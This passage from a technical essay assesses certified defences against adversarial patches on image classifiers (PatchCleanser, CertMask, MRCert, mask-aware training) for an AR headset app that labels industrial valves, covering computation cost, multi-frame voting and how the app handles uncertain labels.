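The claim about computation is doubtful. In this test, each mask is 48 pixels wide and the patch about 32, so a mask fully covers only patches whose centre lies in a square 16 pixels wide. Six masks have to cover each position, three horizontally by two vertically. The paper's formula then gives

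(3 × 224 / 16) × (2 × 224 / 16) = 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks

At 10 milliseconds each, this takes almost 12 seconds, compared with 360 milliseconds for PatchCleanser's first round. Avoiding a second round saves time only if the first round is small enough.

The guarantee also has a gap, because the theorems prove that enough masks cover the patch but not that the voting rule then picks the correct label. If the answers disagree, CertMask returns a label that appears exactly six times, or the majority label if there isn't one. If the six masks that cover the patch give the correct answer, and one that covers most of it does too, the correct label has seven votes. The six-vote rule then doesn't apply, and the wrong label wins with 1,169 votes. Until someone proves that this can't happen, the 75.5% figure isn't an established guarantee.

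### When a small tag decides the label

PatchCleanser works best when an object remains recognisable with parts of it covered. A dog usually does, but two valves may differ only in their tags, which a mask can cover. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar problem with speed limit signs, where a mask can hide the digits.

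PatchCleanser with an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier certified only 4.8% of 2,000 sign images against a patch covering 2.4% of the image. In a smaller network, a single mask over the centre raised the error rate to 50–59%. Saxena and colleagues then trained the classifier on images covered by pairs of PatchCleanser's masks, choosing central masks more often.

| ResNet-50 with PatchCleanser | Ordinary training | Training with masks |
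|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no attack | 96.1% | 93.7% |
| Certified accuracy | 4.8% | 60.0% |
| Accuracy with an adversarial patch | 74.6% | 85.7% |

With ordinary training, the classifier scored 76.6% against patches when PatchCleanser wasn't used. Adding PatchCleanser lowered the score slightly because the classifier couldn't recognise the masked signs.

The attack was digital and aimed at the undefended classifiers, so an adaptive attacker could push the 85.7% lower, but not below the certified 60.0% on the same images. Training with masks can't fully solve the valve problem. If a mask hides the whole tag and the valves look the same, no classifier can tell them apart, and PatchCleanser can't certify the image. The app would need other clues, such as the pipes around the valve or its position on a plan.

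The worker also can't tell from a certified accuracy of 60.0% whether the label they are seeing is safe. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain in *MRCert* that the usual masking test can't certify an image that already contains a successful patch. Covering the patch changes the label, so the masked versions can't all get the same label as the unmasked image.

MRCert tests combinations of up to four masks and can certify some patched images, including 35.1% on ImageNet with a patch 16 pixels wide. With a set of 36 masks, certifying even an unpatched image would take 7,806 predictions, or 78 seconds at 10 milliseconds each. That delay might be acceptable to an inspector reviewing stored photographs, but not to a worker waiting at a valve.

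These certificates also apply to labels for a whole image. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends PatchCleanser's method to images with several labels, but the valve app must also locate each object. If it first uses an ordinary detector to find the valves, a patch can still make that detector miss one.

### What the headset's chip can afford

No one appears to have published measurements of these defences' delay or energy use on a headset or smart glasses. The Jetson boards used in *PatchBlock* are closer to a headset than a workstation is, but they don't also have to track a wearer's head and draw overlays.

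*EdgeShield* (2024) compares the delay and energy use of a patch detector with those of the full recognition model. The detector uses only the early layers of a network, which take less computation than the whole network. A headset could run such a check often and start a slower defence only when the check finds something suspicious. However, an attacker who gets past the check would also avoid the slower defence.

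Some attacks slow a detector down by overloading the step that sorts through its candidate boxes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can't Slow me Down*, name augmented reality among the applications that need fast detection. They used adversarial training against these attacks and report that it restored the speed on a Jetson Orin NX from 13 to 43 frames a second.

To save computation, the PatchCleanser paper suggests defending only some of a video's frames. Protecting one frame a second would take at least 36 predictions, slightly more than the 30 an undefended classifier makes when it runs on every frame at 30 frames a second. Valves don't move, so the app could attach the protected label to the valve's position and let tracking hold it there, though tracking would also hold a wrong label in place.

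### Do many frames make recognition safer?

The app could also compare answers from several frames. If a patch fools each frame independently with probability *q*, it fools a majority of five with probability

10*q*³(1 − *q*)² + 5*q*⁴(1 − *q*) + *q*⁵

If an attack succeeds on each frame independently with probability *q*, its chance of winning a majority vote over five frames is 16% for *q* = 0.3, so voting helps. For *q* = 0.6, the chance is 68%, so voting makes the attack more successful. More frames strengthen both effects. With 15 frames, the probabilities are 5% and 79%.

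Frames that show the same patch from almost the same place aren't independent. Suppose the patch fools 90% of frames from a quarter of the places where the worker might stand, and 10% from the rest. The average is still 30%, but the five-frame vote goes wrong 25% of the time, instead of the 16% expected from independent frames. Adding frames hardly helps, because a worker standing in a bad place stays there for all of them.

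Frames taken from different directions help more, but the headset's two cameras are too close together to provide them unless the worker moves. At 2 m, the viewing directions of cameras 6.4 cm apart differ by less than 2 degrees. To change the angle by 15 degrees, the worker has to step about 54 cm to the side.

Yuan and Zhang's photographs of printed patches give a rough idea of the benefit, if we assume that an app takes one picture from each of their three ranges of angle and that the patches' success rates are independent across those ranges.

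| Distance | Patch succeeds from straight on | Succeeds in at least two of three views | Succeeds in all three views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 62.6% | 19% | 0.04% |
| 1–3 m | 60.7% | 63% | 20% |

The side view nearly always exposes the patch at close range. At 1 to 3 m, a majority vote doesn't help, because the patches also worked from the side. The estimate comes from only seven objects and doesn't cover a patch designed to evade this check.

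Requiring all three views to agree gives more protection but rejects more correct labels. If each view is right 95% of the time without an attack, and the errors are independent, all three are right only 86% of the time. The worker also has to walk around the valve, which pipes or a wall may prevent.

### What to do with a suspicious label

When the views or masked copies disagree, the app can withhold the label instead of pointing the user to the drain valve. Some certified defences guarantee only such a warning, which is easier than guaranteeing the right label. One of these, Minority Reports, reached a certified accuracy of up to 74.3% in the PatchCleanser researchers' tests, but only by labelling fewer clean images correctly. At the same accuracy on clean images, its certified accuracy was about the same as PatchCleanser's.

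Refusing to label an object also lets an attacker remove labels at will. A missing label may only delay routine maintenance, but if the pump is overheating, that delay may be enough to achieve the attacker's goal. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) notes that defences of this kind often have to fall back on another procedure, so the app needs a fallback that works without the detector.

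Showing uncertainty keeps more information in view, but the number displayed has to reflect how likely the label is to be correct. A detector's confidence score is a poor choice because the attacker can raise it along with the wrong label. The share of masked copies that agree can also mislead. In the PatchCleanser example, 35 of 36 copies gave the wrong answer, so a display based on that share would show 97% for "cooling water". It would be better to show both names with a note that either could be correct.

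Asking the wearer to confirm relies on her own eyes, which the patch doesn't fool. The app has to ask rarely enough that she still takes the question seriously. A check that raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless views would interrupt her 1,440 times in an eight-hour shift if it ran once a second, but only about twice if it ran only before she operated a valve and she did so 40 times.

The wording of the app's question also matters. If the question is "Is this the cooling-water valve?", the wearer may say yes because the label over the object already identifies it as that valve. The app could instead hide the label, have the wearer read out the number on the metal tag, and compare it with the plant's records. This adds almost no load to the headset's chip, but it fails if someone has swapped the tags.
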